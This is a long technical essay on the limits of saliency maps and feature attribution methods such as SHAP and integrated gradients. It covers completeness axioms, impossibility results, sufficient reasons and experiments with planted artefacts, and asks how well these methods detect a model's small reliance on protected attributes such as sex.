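Other display choices hide more features. The researchers also set every score below the 30th percentile to zero in their tests on retinal photographs. To draw outlines around important areas, their software removed small isolated spots, then ranked the remaining areas by total score and kept only the top few. A feature that consists of many small spots, or that ranks just below the cut-off, disappears.

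Five ophthalmologists compared these displays while grading eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy. On 87 images, they preferred the unclipped maps to the clipped ones by about two to one, even though the unclipped maps missed important features more often. The clipped maps more often highlighted features that the doctors considered irrelevant. On another 51 images, the doctors preferred outlines to clipped maps by a similar margin, although the outlines also missed important features more often.

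These preferences are a poor guide for an audit. The doctors wanted help with a diagnosis, so marks unrelated to the disease distracted them, but such a mark may be the most useful part of the map to an auditor. For example, one clipped map highlighted a notch at the edge of the retinal photograph, which is not a sign of disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to use the notch because certain makes of camera supplied most of the images of certain stages of the disease. They recommend giving viewers control over the display, for example with a slider.

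### Why the completeness axiom is a weak guarantee

The completeness axiom constrains only the sum of the scores, so a map can satisfy it and still omit features. Haddad and colleagues point out that a bad map can be made to satisfy the axiom by multiplying all its scores by the same number. This works even for a map that gives every pixel the same score. If the scores must sum to 0.8 and the photograph has 50,176 pixels, giving each pixel a score of about 0.000016 satisfies the axiom but explains nothing. On a display scaled to the highest score, a map looks the same before and after the multiplication.

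They also ran a computer search for a saliency map of a jellyfish photograph, with satisfying the axiom as the only goal. The resulting map satisfied the axiom but was mostly noise. Adding a preference for smoothness replaced the noise with blotches left over from the search's random starting point.

Completeness is much more restrictive when combined with other axioms. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) add two. Sensitivity, in their version, requires a score of zero for any feature that never affects the output. Linearity requires a feature's score for a sum of two models to equal the sum of its scores for each. They prove that any method satisfying all three axioms scores each feature as its gradient times its distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. For smooth models, and under a further continuity condition, the remainder is at most a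 constant times the number of features times the model's greatest curvature. They consider these axioms too restrictive and keep only linearity in their own framework.

The three axioms together still allow a method to miss a weak feature. Sensitivity requires a score of zero for a feature that the model never uses, but it doesn't require a nonzero score for one that the model does use. In the hair and make-up example, integrated gradients satisfy all three axioms and give make-up a score of zero.

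### Asking for agreement on many sub-regions

Haddad and colleagues try to strengthen the axiom by applying it to parts of the image. Their method covers different parts of a photograph, records the model's response to what remains visible, and looks for scores that add up to the recorded response in each case. The response is the class's probability for the partly covered photograph minus its probability for a black image.

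They illustrate this with a photograph of an owl. The model's response for "great grey owl" is 0.8 for the whole image, and it stays at 0.8 in three versions with different areas blacked out. Only a central stripe is visible in all four images. If no score is negative, the scores in the visible area can add up to 0.8 every time only if the stripe gets the entire 0.8 and everything else gets zero. A map that gave every area the same score would fail this test, because its total would shrink with the visible area.

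In practice the method uses 1,000 random masks made of square patches and minimises the average mismatch. If *a* is the map, *M* the set of masks, *r*(*x*ᵐ) the response to the image under mask *m*, and *a·m* the sum of the scores that the mask leaves visible, the loss is

$$L_c=\frac{1}{2|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\frac{1}{|m|}\big(r(x^m)-a\cdot m\big)^2$$

where |*M*| is the number of masks and |*m*| the number of visible pixels. Each correction spreads the mismatch evenly over the visible pixels. If 1,000 visible pixels have a response of 0.6 and their scores add up to 0.4, a full correction for that mask alone raises each score by 0.0002. The software starts from random scores and makes 500 rounds of corrections, taking all the masks into account each time.

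Exact agreement is often impossible. In the picture of the two birds, the response is almost 1 for each half alone and for the whole image, but two scores of 1 add up to 2. With just these three masks, giving each bird a score of about 0.75 minimizes the loss. Each score is then too low for its half, and their total of about 1.5 is too high for the whole image, but the map at least marks both birds.

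This approach suits weak features better than a search for the smallest region does, because some masks hide the strong feature and leave the weak one visible. In the example of the doctor's photograph, a blank image gives a probability of 50%, and each response is the change from that value. The response is 0.40 with the coat and face visible, 0.38 with only the coat and 0.05 with only the face. If these cases count equally, the best-fitting scores are about 0.37 for the coat and 0.04 for the face. The face still gets a score, though only about a tenth of the coat's.

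The full method adds two penalties to the loss, one on the total size of the scores and one on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The size penalty can remove weak features. In the doctor example, a penalty just strong enough to reduce the face's score to zero would still leave the coat with a score of 0.33. *Soft Local Completeness* reports that the penalties had mixed effects on measures of faithfulness but made the maps look cleaner and more focused to people. This is an aesthetic reason for using them, so an auditor might prefer to switch the size penalty off.

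Haddad and colleagues tested the new method on 10,000 photographs. They used a deletion test, where lower is better, and an insertion test, which reveals the highest-scoring pixels first, so higher is better. With a small vision transformer, a common type of image network, the new method scored 12.5 on deletion and 66.5 on insertion. The older methods' best scores were 14.9 and 60.8.

These tests mostly measure whether a method finds the strongest features, but Hesse and colleagues' FunnyBirds test also has a separate score for how well a method covers the parts that matter. With one network, ResNet-50, the new method scored 0.85 on coverage and integrated gradients scored 0.86. The new method still led overall, 0.78 to 0.63, because it scored higher on correctness and on telling classes apart. So far, better agreement on sub-regions has not brought a clear gain in coverage.

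### What one score per feature cannot express

Part of the difficulty is that a map has too few numbers. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that for piecewise-linear models, which include many neural networks, no saliency map can in general satisfy both completeness and a property they call weak dependence. A piecewise-linear model divides the possible inputs into regions, and within each region its output is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, with the same weights and constant throughout. Weak dependence means that the map, like this formula, stays the same throughout a region. They define completeness more broadly than the axiom does. A map is complete if the output can be calculated from the map and the input, or, when the baseline also has a map, if the output's difference from the baseline output can be calculated from both maps and both inputs.

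The proof relies on counting: with *D* features, the formula in a region has *D* weights and one constant, or *D* + 1 numbers, but a map has only *D* scores. Two different formulas must therefore share a map. If the map also determined the output, the two formulas would agree on every input near the one in question and so be the same formula, which is a contradiction. If the method uses a baseline, the proof requires the constants to differ between regions. The contradiction can disappear if the network has no constants, or if the input and the baseline lie in the same region.

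Their example shows what happens to a method that chooses completeness. The output is *x*₁ + 3*x*₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give these scores:

| Input | Score of *x*₁ | Score of *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

At all three inputs, the output is three times as sensitive to *x*₁ as to *x*₂, yet the scores shift from favouring *x*₂ to favouring *x*₁. The scores are correct as shares of the change from the baseline. But for someone who wants to know which feature would matter more if it changed now, the first row favours the wrong feature and the second favours neither. At (1.5, 1.5), a display of only the top feature would leave out the more influential one.

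Srinivas and Fleuret's solution is to score the network's internal constants as well as the input features. Together, these scores add up exactly to the output and satisfy weak dependence. To make a picture, however, their FullGrad method has to combine all the scores into one map over the image, which it does by discarding signs and rescaling the layers. They acknowledge that the resulting map is approximate and has the same limitation as every other saliency map.

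### What a score of zero allows a user to conclude

The most important inference in an audit is from a score near zero to the conclusion that the model does not use the feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, *PNAS*, January 2024) quotes a study of cancer trials that made this inference. That study took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that a trial eligibility rule had no effect on its measure of survival.

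Suppose a lender's model adds 0.05 to the logit for every year of age up to 30 and subtracts 0.05 for every year after that. If the baseline applicant is 20, a 40-year-old who differs only in age gets the same logit as the baseline. The completeness axiom then requires the score for age to be zero, although the applicant's next birthday will lower the logit by 0.05. Age would also score zero in a model that ignores it, so the score can't be used to distinguish the two models.

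Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general for methods that satisfy both completeness and a form of linearity, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity here means that if a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score its own effect would get alone. For any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both, so no rule based on the scores alone can guarantee better results than guessing. For instance, a rule guaranteed to catch at least 70% of the models that respond to a feature cannot also be guaranteed to clear more than 30% of those that do not.

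The theorem applies to classes of models flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way near the baseline, which include ordinary neural networks. But it covers the worst case, and the methods might work better on trained networks than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. One task was to judge from the size of a feature's score whether small changes in that feature affected the output more than small changes in most other features did. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

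The image result applies less to audits than it may seem to, because each feature was a single pixel and auditors care about larger features, such as a face. The task also concerned small changes near the input. Replacing "woman" with "man" is a large change, and if the baseline differs from the applicant only in that entry, the completeness axiom gives the exact effect of the replacement.

Later work disputes the theorem's importance more than its truth. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the result unsurprising, because nobody should expect a linear summary to fit a highly non-linear model. It then proves that ordinary attributions fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for methods that score groups of features instead of single ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* says Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity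 cannot coexist. This misreads the theorem, which limits what users can infer from methods that have both properties, such as SHAP and integrated gradients.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines more generally when an explanation gives people information about a model that they could not get from its prediction. Even a perfectly faithful explanation can fail to do this. One of the paper's examples is the gradient of a piecewise-constant function. A decision tree that refuses everyone who spends more than 35% of their income on debt has a gradient of zero for almost every applicant, and so does a tree that refuses all women, so the saliency maps for both are correct but blank.

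Bilodeau and colleagues' own recommendation is to query the model directly. To check one feature, the tester picks *n* random values within a range δ and sees whether the output ever moves by more than ε. If the output can change by at most *L* for each unit of the feature, the chance of catching a model that responds is at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and the test never raises a false alarm. With *L* = 1, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance. The cost rises steeply when several features might act only in combination. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the same precision takes about 20,000 queries. This is cheap for a named attribute such as age, but it quickly becomes impractical for an auditor who doesn't know where in an image to look.

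### What a linear model preserves

Attribution methods don't always lose weak features. In a linear model every feature has a fixed weight, so there is no saturation or competition. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) shows that integrated gradients, SHAP and the gradient times the distance from the baseline are identical for such a model if they use the same baseline and explain the same output. Each scores a feature as its weight times its distance from the baseline. The three can give different results once the model has a non-linear layer.

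The lender's model is linear, and for the man who earns 40,000, the raw score for sex is a tenth of the score for income. If sex is missing from his report, the display left it out. On a scale where income gets a brightness of 255, sex gets about 26, and a rule that hides everything below 15% of the maximum would remove it. If the portrait classifier is also linear, its raw scores likewise include the 2,000 pixels from which it picks up signs of sex. Nobody would see those pixels on the map, but anyone with the raw scores and an outline of the face could add up the pixels' scores.

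Even in a linear model, a feature scores zero when its value equals the baseline. The lender's baseline applicant is a woman, so sex scores exactly zero for every woman, even though changing the entry to "man" would add 0.2 to her logit. The same problem occurs with photographs, where the baseline is usually black. A completely black pixel always scores zero under integrated gradients, even if the classifier relies on black hair.

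## When a small effect of a protected attribute matters

An auditor with the correct raw scores could see that the lender's model adds 0.2 to every man's logit, and would then have to decide whether to act on it. The addition makes no difference to most decisions, but no woman receives it, so its effect does not average out across women as a random error would.

### How a small penalty becomes a gap between groups

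The missing 0.2 is a penalty on women. If a man has a 50% chance of approval, a woman with the same record has a 45% chance, a ratio of 0.90. If he has a 10% chance, she has an 8.3% chance, a ratio of 0.83. The ratio falls as approval becomes less likely, but it stays above e^−0.2, or about 0.82.

This calculation assumes that the lender approves people at random, using the model's probabilities. A fixed cut-off is more realistic, and it changes the result. The penalty then makes no difference to women far above or far below the cut-off. It reverses the decision only for those who would have passed by less than 0.2. The table shows the effect on 10,000 men and 10,000 women whose logits, before the penalty, follow the same bell curve with a standard deviation of 1:

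| Men approved | Women approved | Women refused because of the penalty | Ratio of approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,207 | 793 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 692 | 308 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 58 | 42 | 0.58 |

In the middle row, the penalty changes only about 3% of the decisions about women, but it removes almost a third of their approvals. An auditor who inspected saliency maps for 30 randomly chosen women would probably see just one decision that the penalty reversed.

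Small penalties also compound over several stages. If an employer has three rounds of selection, a man with a 50% chance of passing each one has a 12.5% chance of passing all three. A woman with a 45% chance in each round has a 9.1% chance of passing all three, so the ratio of her chance to his falls from 0.90 after one round to 0.73 after three.

The law treats the direct use of a protected attribute and unequal outcomes as separate matters. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to treat applicants worse because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since 1991 a plaintiff has needed to show only that the attribute was a "motivating factor", even if other factors contributed, although the remedies are narrower if the employer would have made the same decision anyway. Unequal outcomes come under the doctrine of disparate impact, which lets an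 employer defend a practice as job-related and necessary. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, though a smaller gap can also count. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but it did not repeal the statute, which also allows private lawsuits. British law separates direct from indirect discrimination, and in general an employer can justify only the indirect kind.

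A model that directly uses sex to apply a penalty of 0.2 passes the four-fifths guideline when the lender approves half of the men, but the same penalty fails when the lender approves a tenth of them.

### Sufficient reasons and complete reasons

Group rates do not show whether sex decided a particular case. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) exactly defines the reasons for a decision when a classifier's features and decisions are all yes or no. A sufficient reason is a set of the applicant's characteristics that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and dropping any one of them would lose the guarantee. The complete reason is all the sufficient reasons joined by "or".

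Under one definition, a decision is biased if changing only protected features would change it, and a classifier is biased if it can make at least one biased decision. In one example, a college admits applicants who have good grades and meet at least one of three other conditions: they passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are the protected features.

| Applicant | Exam | Sex | Rich hometown | Decision | Sufficient reasons |
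|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | failed | man | yes | admit | grades and sex; grades and hometown |
| Lisa | passed | woman | yes | admit | grades and exam; grades and hometown |
| Heather | failed | woman | yes | admit | grades and hometown |
| Nancy | failed | woman | no | refuse | exam, sex and hometown |

All four have good grades. Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision is biased exactly when every one of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature. If one reason contains none, it still holds when the protected features change, so the decision stays the same. Conversely, if no change to the protected features can alter the decision, the other features are enough to guarantee it, so some sufficient reason consists only of them. Bob's admission is therefore biased and Lisa's is not.

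Lisa's second reason nevertheless proves that the classifier is biased. Because that reason is minimal, good grades alone do not guarantee admission. So the classifier must reject some applicant with good grades who is not from a rich hometown, but would admit the same applicant from a rich one. Nancy and Heather, who differ only in hometown, are an example.

### What a single reason can leave out

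Suppose the college tells Lisa that it admitted her because she had good grades and passed the exam. This explanation is faithful, and it passes a retention test perfectly, since those two facts guarantee her admission. But it omits that a rich hometown can replace the exam, which Lisa would have learned from the complete reason, "good grades, and either the exam or a rich hometown".

In Bob's case, the explanation "good grades and a rich hometown" includes one protected feature but leaves out the other, his sex. A counterfactual test can also miss a biased decision if it changes protected attributes one at a time. Changing only Bob's sex produces Heather's application, which the college also accepts. Changing only his hometown makes no difference, because he is still a man. The tester has to change both to get a refusal.

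A single sufficient reason is more reliable for detecting bias when the decision depends on one particular protected feature. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) describes an applicant, Luna, whose admission has four sufficient reasons. All four include her rich hometown, so showing any one of them would expose the bias.

An incomplete list of reasons can also make an unbiased decision look biased. Darwiche and Hirth discuss a classifier that accepts anyone with X and Z, or with Y but not Z. Someone who has all three features has two sufficient reasons, "X and Z" and "X and Y", but some older algorithms may find only the first. If Y is protected, they miss the evidence that the classifier is biased. If Z is protected, the decision wrongly looks biased because the only listed reason contains Z.

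Their algorithm avoids this by computing the complete reason as a single logical circuit. It takes time proportional to the size of the classifier's circuit, even when the number of sufficient reasons is enormous. But someone first has to translate the classifier into a suitable circuit, which is possible for decision trees and some neural networks but impractical for auditing a large image model.

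Age raises another problem because it has more than two values. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, describes a decision tree that returns yes for a 42-year-old with a body mass index of 28. The complete reason is that the person is at least 40 and has an index between 27 and 30, which mostly restates the record. Darwiche's newer "general reason" is that the person is at least 18 with an index of at least 27, or at least 40 with an index of at least 25. An auditor can tell from this that the decision would be the same for a 25-year-old with the same index, but not for a 17-year-old.

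These definitions are consistent with how the cut-off works. If the lender approves anyone above 35%, the man with a 45% chance of repayment would still get his loan as a woman with 40%. The classifier is biased even though its decision about him is not, because it would refuse some woman whose score falls just short. The biased decisions are those about applicants within 0.2 of the cut-off.

### Images with several sufficient regions

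In *One Explanation Is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each photograph into a grid of 49 squares and searched for minimal sets of squares that were sufficient to keep at least 90% of the network's confidence in its label. They found that a photograph often has several such sets, so a single saliency map gives an incomplete account of the classification.

A classifier might recognise a doctor either from a white coat or from a man's face together with a stethoscope. If the map for a man in a white coat marks only the coat, it is like Lisa's explanation. The coat is enough for the classifier to recognise him as a doctor, and the decision may not depend on his face. But the classifier would also recognise a male doctor with a stethoscope and no coat, and it might not recognise a female doctor dressed the same way.

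Shitole and colleagues replaced the single map with a graph that starts from several sufficient sets and shows how the network's confidence falls as more squares are removed from each. In their user study, people with these graphs predicted the effect of covering parts of an image better than people with ordinary maps. The search does not try every combination of squares, so the graph can still leave out a set that contains the face.

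### A Shapley value of zero for a feature that matters

SHAP can also miss a relevant feature, even though it scores every feature instead of showing only one reason. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a feature relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one sufficient reason, and they found relevant features with a Shapley value of exactly zero.

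One of their examples has three yes-or-no features. If the first is "yes", the output equals the second feature, and otherwise it equals the third. Suppose the first feature is sex and the other two are results on tests A and B, so the model judges men on test A and women on test B. For a man who would pass both, the Shapley values are 0.375 for test A, 0.125 for test B and zero for sex. An auditor who read these values would conclude that sex had no influence, even though the model judges men and women on different tests.

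A defender of SHAP could reply that this man would have passed as a woman too, so zero is the right score for his sex. A smaller example in Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, rules out that reply. Here the two features can stand for sex and having a guarantor. The model gives every man a score of 1, a woman with a guarantor 1.5 and a woman without one −0.5. Half of all applicants are men, and half of each sex have a guarantor. To explain the score of a man with a guarantor, SHAP uses these averages:

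| What is known about him | Average output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 |
| He is a man | 1 |
| He has a guarantor | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

Revealing his sex first raises the average from 0.75 to 1, and revealing it second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. The Shapley value for sex is the mean of these two changes, +0.25 and −0.25, which is zero. Revealing the guarantor adds 0.5 when done first and nothing when done second, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

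Both values are misleading about what his score depended on. The guarantor makes no difference to any man's score. His sex alone fixes his score at 1, and changing it would raise the score to 1.5. Létoffé and colleagues also constructed smooth versions of the example, so the problem isn't caused by sudden jumps in the output.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), by the same critics, proves that such misleading functions exist for every number of features above two or three. The proof does not show that they are common in trained models.

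Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) examined two published decision trees in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*. An irrelevant feature had a larger score than a relevant one in 151 of 768 possible cases (19.7%) for the first tree and in 82 of 486 (16.8%) for the second. Relevant features appear to score exactly zero much less often, since they report only two such cases for the first tree. That tree diagnoses a disease from symptoms, age, sex and whether the patient lives in a rural or urban area. In one of the two cases, the area was relevant and scored zero, while sex was irrelevant and scored 0.0004. Their counts treat every combination of features as equally likely, so the rates among real patients could be higher or lower.

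The SHAP software adds errors because it usually approximates Shapley values. Huang and Marques-Silva compared its feature rankings with those from exact calculation, using small classifiers trained on six public datasets. The two rankings agreed on the order of all the features in only 113 of 3,200 cases.

### Defences and repairs of Shapley scores

One defence of Shapley values is that they measure something different from sufficient reasons, so the two need not agree. Huang and Marques-Silva reject this, saying they cannot see any meaning the scores could have that would not mislead people. This goes too far, because the scores in the guarantor example divide up the difference between the man's output of 1 and the average of 0.75, and they correctly show that his sex contributed zero to that difference. But the zero would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether his sex affected his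 output, because it did.

The auditor can answer the question by using a baseline that differs from the man only in sex. When the baseline is a woman who also has a guarantor, his sex gets a score of −0.5. But baselines don't solve the problem in general. Huang and Marques-Silva report that in their first experiments, baseline versions of Shapley values produced misleading results far more often than the standard version.

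Other defenders appeal to SHAP's record. Létoffé and colleagues quote a 2025 paper that acknowledges the method's limitations but cites its "demonstrated effectiveness" and discoveries published in leading journals. They reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, and that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends imperfect methods more broadly. It accepts that nobody knows what a perfect attribution method looks like, but treats such criticisms mostly as guidance for future research and calls the demand for perfect methods "explainability perfectionism".

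SHAP's past successes justify its use in science more than in an audit. A scientist can run an experiment to check a feature that SHAP scores highly, so a misleading high score does limited harm. But the successes provide little evidence about features that SHAP wrongly scored at zero, because few people would have gone on to study those features.

The critics now want to repair Shapley values rather than abandon them. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blame SHAP's use of average outputs. They instead give each set of known features a value of 1 if it determines the prediction and 0 if it does not, and leave the rest of the calculation the same. In the guarantor example, knowing that the applicant is a man determines the output but knowing about the guarantor does not, so sex scores 1 and the guarantor 0. Under this definition, a feature scores zero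 exactly when it is irrelevant.

The repaired score can detect that a feature is relevant, but it doesn't show how large the feature's effect is. In the lender's model, changing any of the three entries changes the logit, so the logit is guaranteed to stay the same only if all three are fixed. Income, debt and sex therefore each score one third, although income has ten times the effect of sex for the man who earns 40,000. An auditor could learn from the repaired score that the lender's model uses sex, but not whether the effect is 0.2 or 2.

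The repaired scores are also hard to compute exactly. *The Explanation Game* (2025) describes software for computing them that needs only a way to check whether a set of features is sufficient. For complex models, the software checks only a sample of inputs, so it can wrongly count a set as sufficient if the sample contains no counterexample. This makes it especially easy to miss a protected attribute that changes few decisions.

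Létoffé and colleagues compared the new software's rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets and concluded that there was "essentially no correlation", but their figures are more mixed. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top features, average agreement was 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers, between 0.3 and 0.4 for census records and 0 for images of handwritten digits. The new definition predicts disagreement with SHAP, but this disagreement does not show which ranking would serve an auditor better.

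### Effects that are too small to matter

Some effects of protected attributes can reasonably be ignored. A penalty of 0.01 logits lowers a 50% chance to 49.75%. If the penalty applied to women and the cut-off approved a tenth of the men, about 17 of every 10,000 women would lose approval, and the women's approval rate would be 0.98 times the men's. Retraining the model might well change the penalty by more than 0.01 logits, or even reverse it. Nearly every input to a neural network has some effect, so almost any model that processes photographs of people would fail a rule that allowed no effect from protected attributes.

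Disclosing a tiny effect takes little work, but removing it can take a lot and might make another error worse. The lender could end the direct effect by deleting the entry for sex and retraining. The developer of a portrait classifier has no such entry to delete, so somebody has to decide how large an effect is acceptable.

The repaired Shapley scores already allow for a tolerance, written δ. Two outputs count as the same if they differ by no more than δ. In the guarantor example, the scores depend heavily on it:

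| Tolerance δ | Score for sex | Score for guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| From 0.5 to just below 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 or more | 0 | 0 |

At a tolerance of 0.5, the difference between an output of 1 for a man and 1.5 for a woman no longer counts. Having a guarantor is then enough to ensure the output, as is being a man, so the two features get equal credit. With a slightly smaller tolerance, sex gets all the credit.

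A tolerance for individual outputs is also the wrong kind for an audit. If outputs within 0.25 logits count as the same, sex counts as irrelevant for every one of the lender's applicants. Yet at a cut-off where the lender approves a tenth of the men, it could still approve women at only 0.69 times the men's rate. The tolerance should therefore limit the difference in approval rates, or the share of decisions that sex reverses, at the cut-off the lender uses. The lender would have to repeat the check whenever the cut-off moved.

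Whoever sets the limit also has to specify whether the tester changes only the entry for sex or the proxies too. Changing both comes closer to measuring the difference in outcomes. Bob's case shows that protected attributes need testing together as well as separately. In images, the limit should apply to the combined effect of all the signs of sex rather than to each pixel. If the decision has several stages, the limit should apply to the final result.

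Finally, the test has to be large enough to detect the effect. Suppose a policy allows sex to reverse at most 0.5% of decisions about women. If a tester changes "woman" to "man" in 600 randomly chosen applications and no decision changes, the tester can be 95% confident that the true share is below 0.5%. With only 100 applications, the same result would rule out only shares above about 3%. For the lender that approves a tenth of the men, the test on 600 women would find about 18 reversed decisions on average, even though the penalty is only 0.2.

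## Experiments with features planted by researchers

The test on 600 women works because the tester already knows to change the entry for sex. Auditors use saliency maps when they don't know which feature to suspect. To find out how well the maps work in that situation, researchers need a model that they already know relies on a particular feature. They usually plant one by adding something to the data, such as a watermark, and making sure that the model relies on it. Then they check whether the maps highlight it.

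### Forcing a model to use a planted feature

With ordinary data, researchers can't tell whether a saliency map is wrong. If the map of an X-ray leaves a corner unmarked, the model may have ignored that corner, or the saliency method may have missed the corner's effect. Asking a doctor where to look doesn't settle the question, because the model can reach the doctor's answer using different parts of the image.

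Adding a feature isn't enough either, since the model may ignore it. Zhou and colleagues found this flaw in an earlier experiment. Its designers had placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the labels perfectly, and claimed that a correct map would mark only the background. A model trained on those images was highly accurate when shown the background alone, the animal alone or both, so a map that marked the animal might have been right.

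The researchers took photographs of two bird species, kept each label with probability *r* and flipped it otherwise. With *r* = 0.5, nothing about the bird helps to predict the new label. They then added an artefact, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label was positive. Only the artefact now predicts the label, so a model that labels 95% of new images correctly must be using it. With 200 test images, the chance of doing that well by guessing is below one in 10⁴⁰.

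A model can also use the absence of a watermark to predict the negative label, so Zhou and colleagues counted the watermark's position as the correct area in images both with and without one.

### What the maps showed in 100 models

Researchers trained 100 networks, each on images of a random pair of similar species with one of five artefacts: blur, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise or a watermark. 70% of the networks reached an accuracy above 95%. A good saliency map for one of these high-accuracy networks should put nearly all of its attribution on the altered area.

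None of the five methods did this consistently. SHAP came closest, putting an average of 69% of the attribution on areas that covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% that random scores would have put there. An average pixel inside the area scored about 3.3 times as much as one outside it, although nothing outside it helped to predict the label. Someone looking at a SHAP map would see marks on the artefact and also on the bird, where they would expect them.

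The maps often showed a watermark's influence better when the watermark was present than when its absence was the reason for the decision. This matters for bias because a model can disadvantage people for lacking a feature. If a classifier recognises doctors partly by their beards, it may fail to recognise a woman as a doctor because she has no beard, and the map may not highlight her chin.

Zhou and colleagues also followed the networks during training. As accuracy rises, a network must be relying more on the artefact, so the artefact's share of the attribution should grow. The share clearly grew only for SHAP with watermarks. For other combinations of method and artefact, the trend was slight or noisy.

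Another 100 runs varied how visible the artefact was, for example by changing the font size of the watermark. SHAP gave larger watermarks a larger share, but the other combinations showed no consistent trend. Fainter artefacts were therefore not always harder to find, but no method found them reliably. People most need a map for these faint artefacts, because they can see a large watermark without one.

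Zhou and colleagues advise developers to do a "dry run" before they analyse a real model, by training a model that is certain to use a known feature and checking that their chosen method marks it. For example, someone auditing a model that classifies portraits could first train one on labels that depend on a small added earring. The method is unsuitable if its maps miss the earring, but a map that marks it shows only that the method can find a feature that decides every label.

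### Birds with removable parts

FunnyBirds, the computer-drawn dataset by Hesse and colleagues, has five informative features in every image instead of one. The software combines 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings into 2,592 possible birds, and the dataset uses 50 of these as species. The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is not an unusual input for the network. Testers can therefore remove a part and measure how much the logit falls without the distortion that affects ordinary deletion tests.

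Three tests measure completeness. A part counts as marked if it receives at least a given share of the total attribution. The retention and deletion tests check only whether the network still names the same species. The third test compares the map with the sets of parts that are sufficient to identify the species, and measures how much of the best-matching set is marked.

Like the other two tests, the third does little to penalise a map for omitting a weaker part. If the tail and wings are enough to identify a species, a map that highlights only those gets a full score, even if the beak also raises the species' logit.

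A map could also pass all three checks by marking everything, so Hesse and colleagues count how many unimportant parts and background objects each map marks. This check makes up half of the final completeness score. They can set the threshold for counting a part as marked at the value that best balances the two halves. An auditor of a real model can't tune the threshold this way because they don't know which features matter to it.

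Hesse and colleagues' correctness test is more useful for weaker features, because swapping the two weakest parts in a map's ranking lowers its score as much as swapping the two strongest. The test measures the correlation between two rankings of the five parts, one by their attributions and the other by how far the logit falls when each is removed. Across 24 combinations of explanation methods and networks, correctness was a weakness of every method. The methods tended to find the important areas but could not reliably show how important each one was.

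Coarse methods such as Grad-CAM and RISE, which scores regions by masking the image at random, tended to be less complete, perhaps because the birds' parts are small. Among the methods that work with any network, integrated gradients did best on average. LIME was about as complete, but its scores were a poor guide to relative importance. BagNet, a network that scores small patches of the image separately and combines the scores linearly, had the best overall result. This fits the earlier finding that attributions are most dependable when a model adds up separate effects.

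### Signals that the auditor does not know about

Unlike Zhou and colleagues and Hesse and colleagues, an auditor usually does not know which part of each map to check. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted a signal in one class of each dataset, which was a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background. To test whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They classed the network as reliant if more than 85% of these images moved to the class with the planted signal, and as normal if fewer than 10% did, whichever signal they added.

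They then measured how similar the maps looked, on a scale where unrelated images score near 0 and identical ones score 1. These are the results for the gradient method and the hospital tag:

| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Reliant network, tagged image: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Normal network, tagged image: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.76 |
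| Reliant and normal networks, untagged image: similarity of their maps | 0.37 | 0.42 |

The maps marked the tag for both the reliant and the normal networks, and for dogs the normal network's maps were closer to a map of the tag alone than the reliant network's were. A marked tag was therefore weak evidence that the network used it. The blurred background was harder to detect than the tag, and the researchers struggled to find it with every method, even when they knew what to look for.

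Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the untagged images that the maps do not reveal an unknown signal. Their figures are less clear-cut. The two networks' maps had a similarity of about 0.4, which is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But an auditor has no normal network for comparison, and the difference cannot identify a tag that isn't in the picture.

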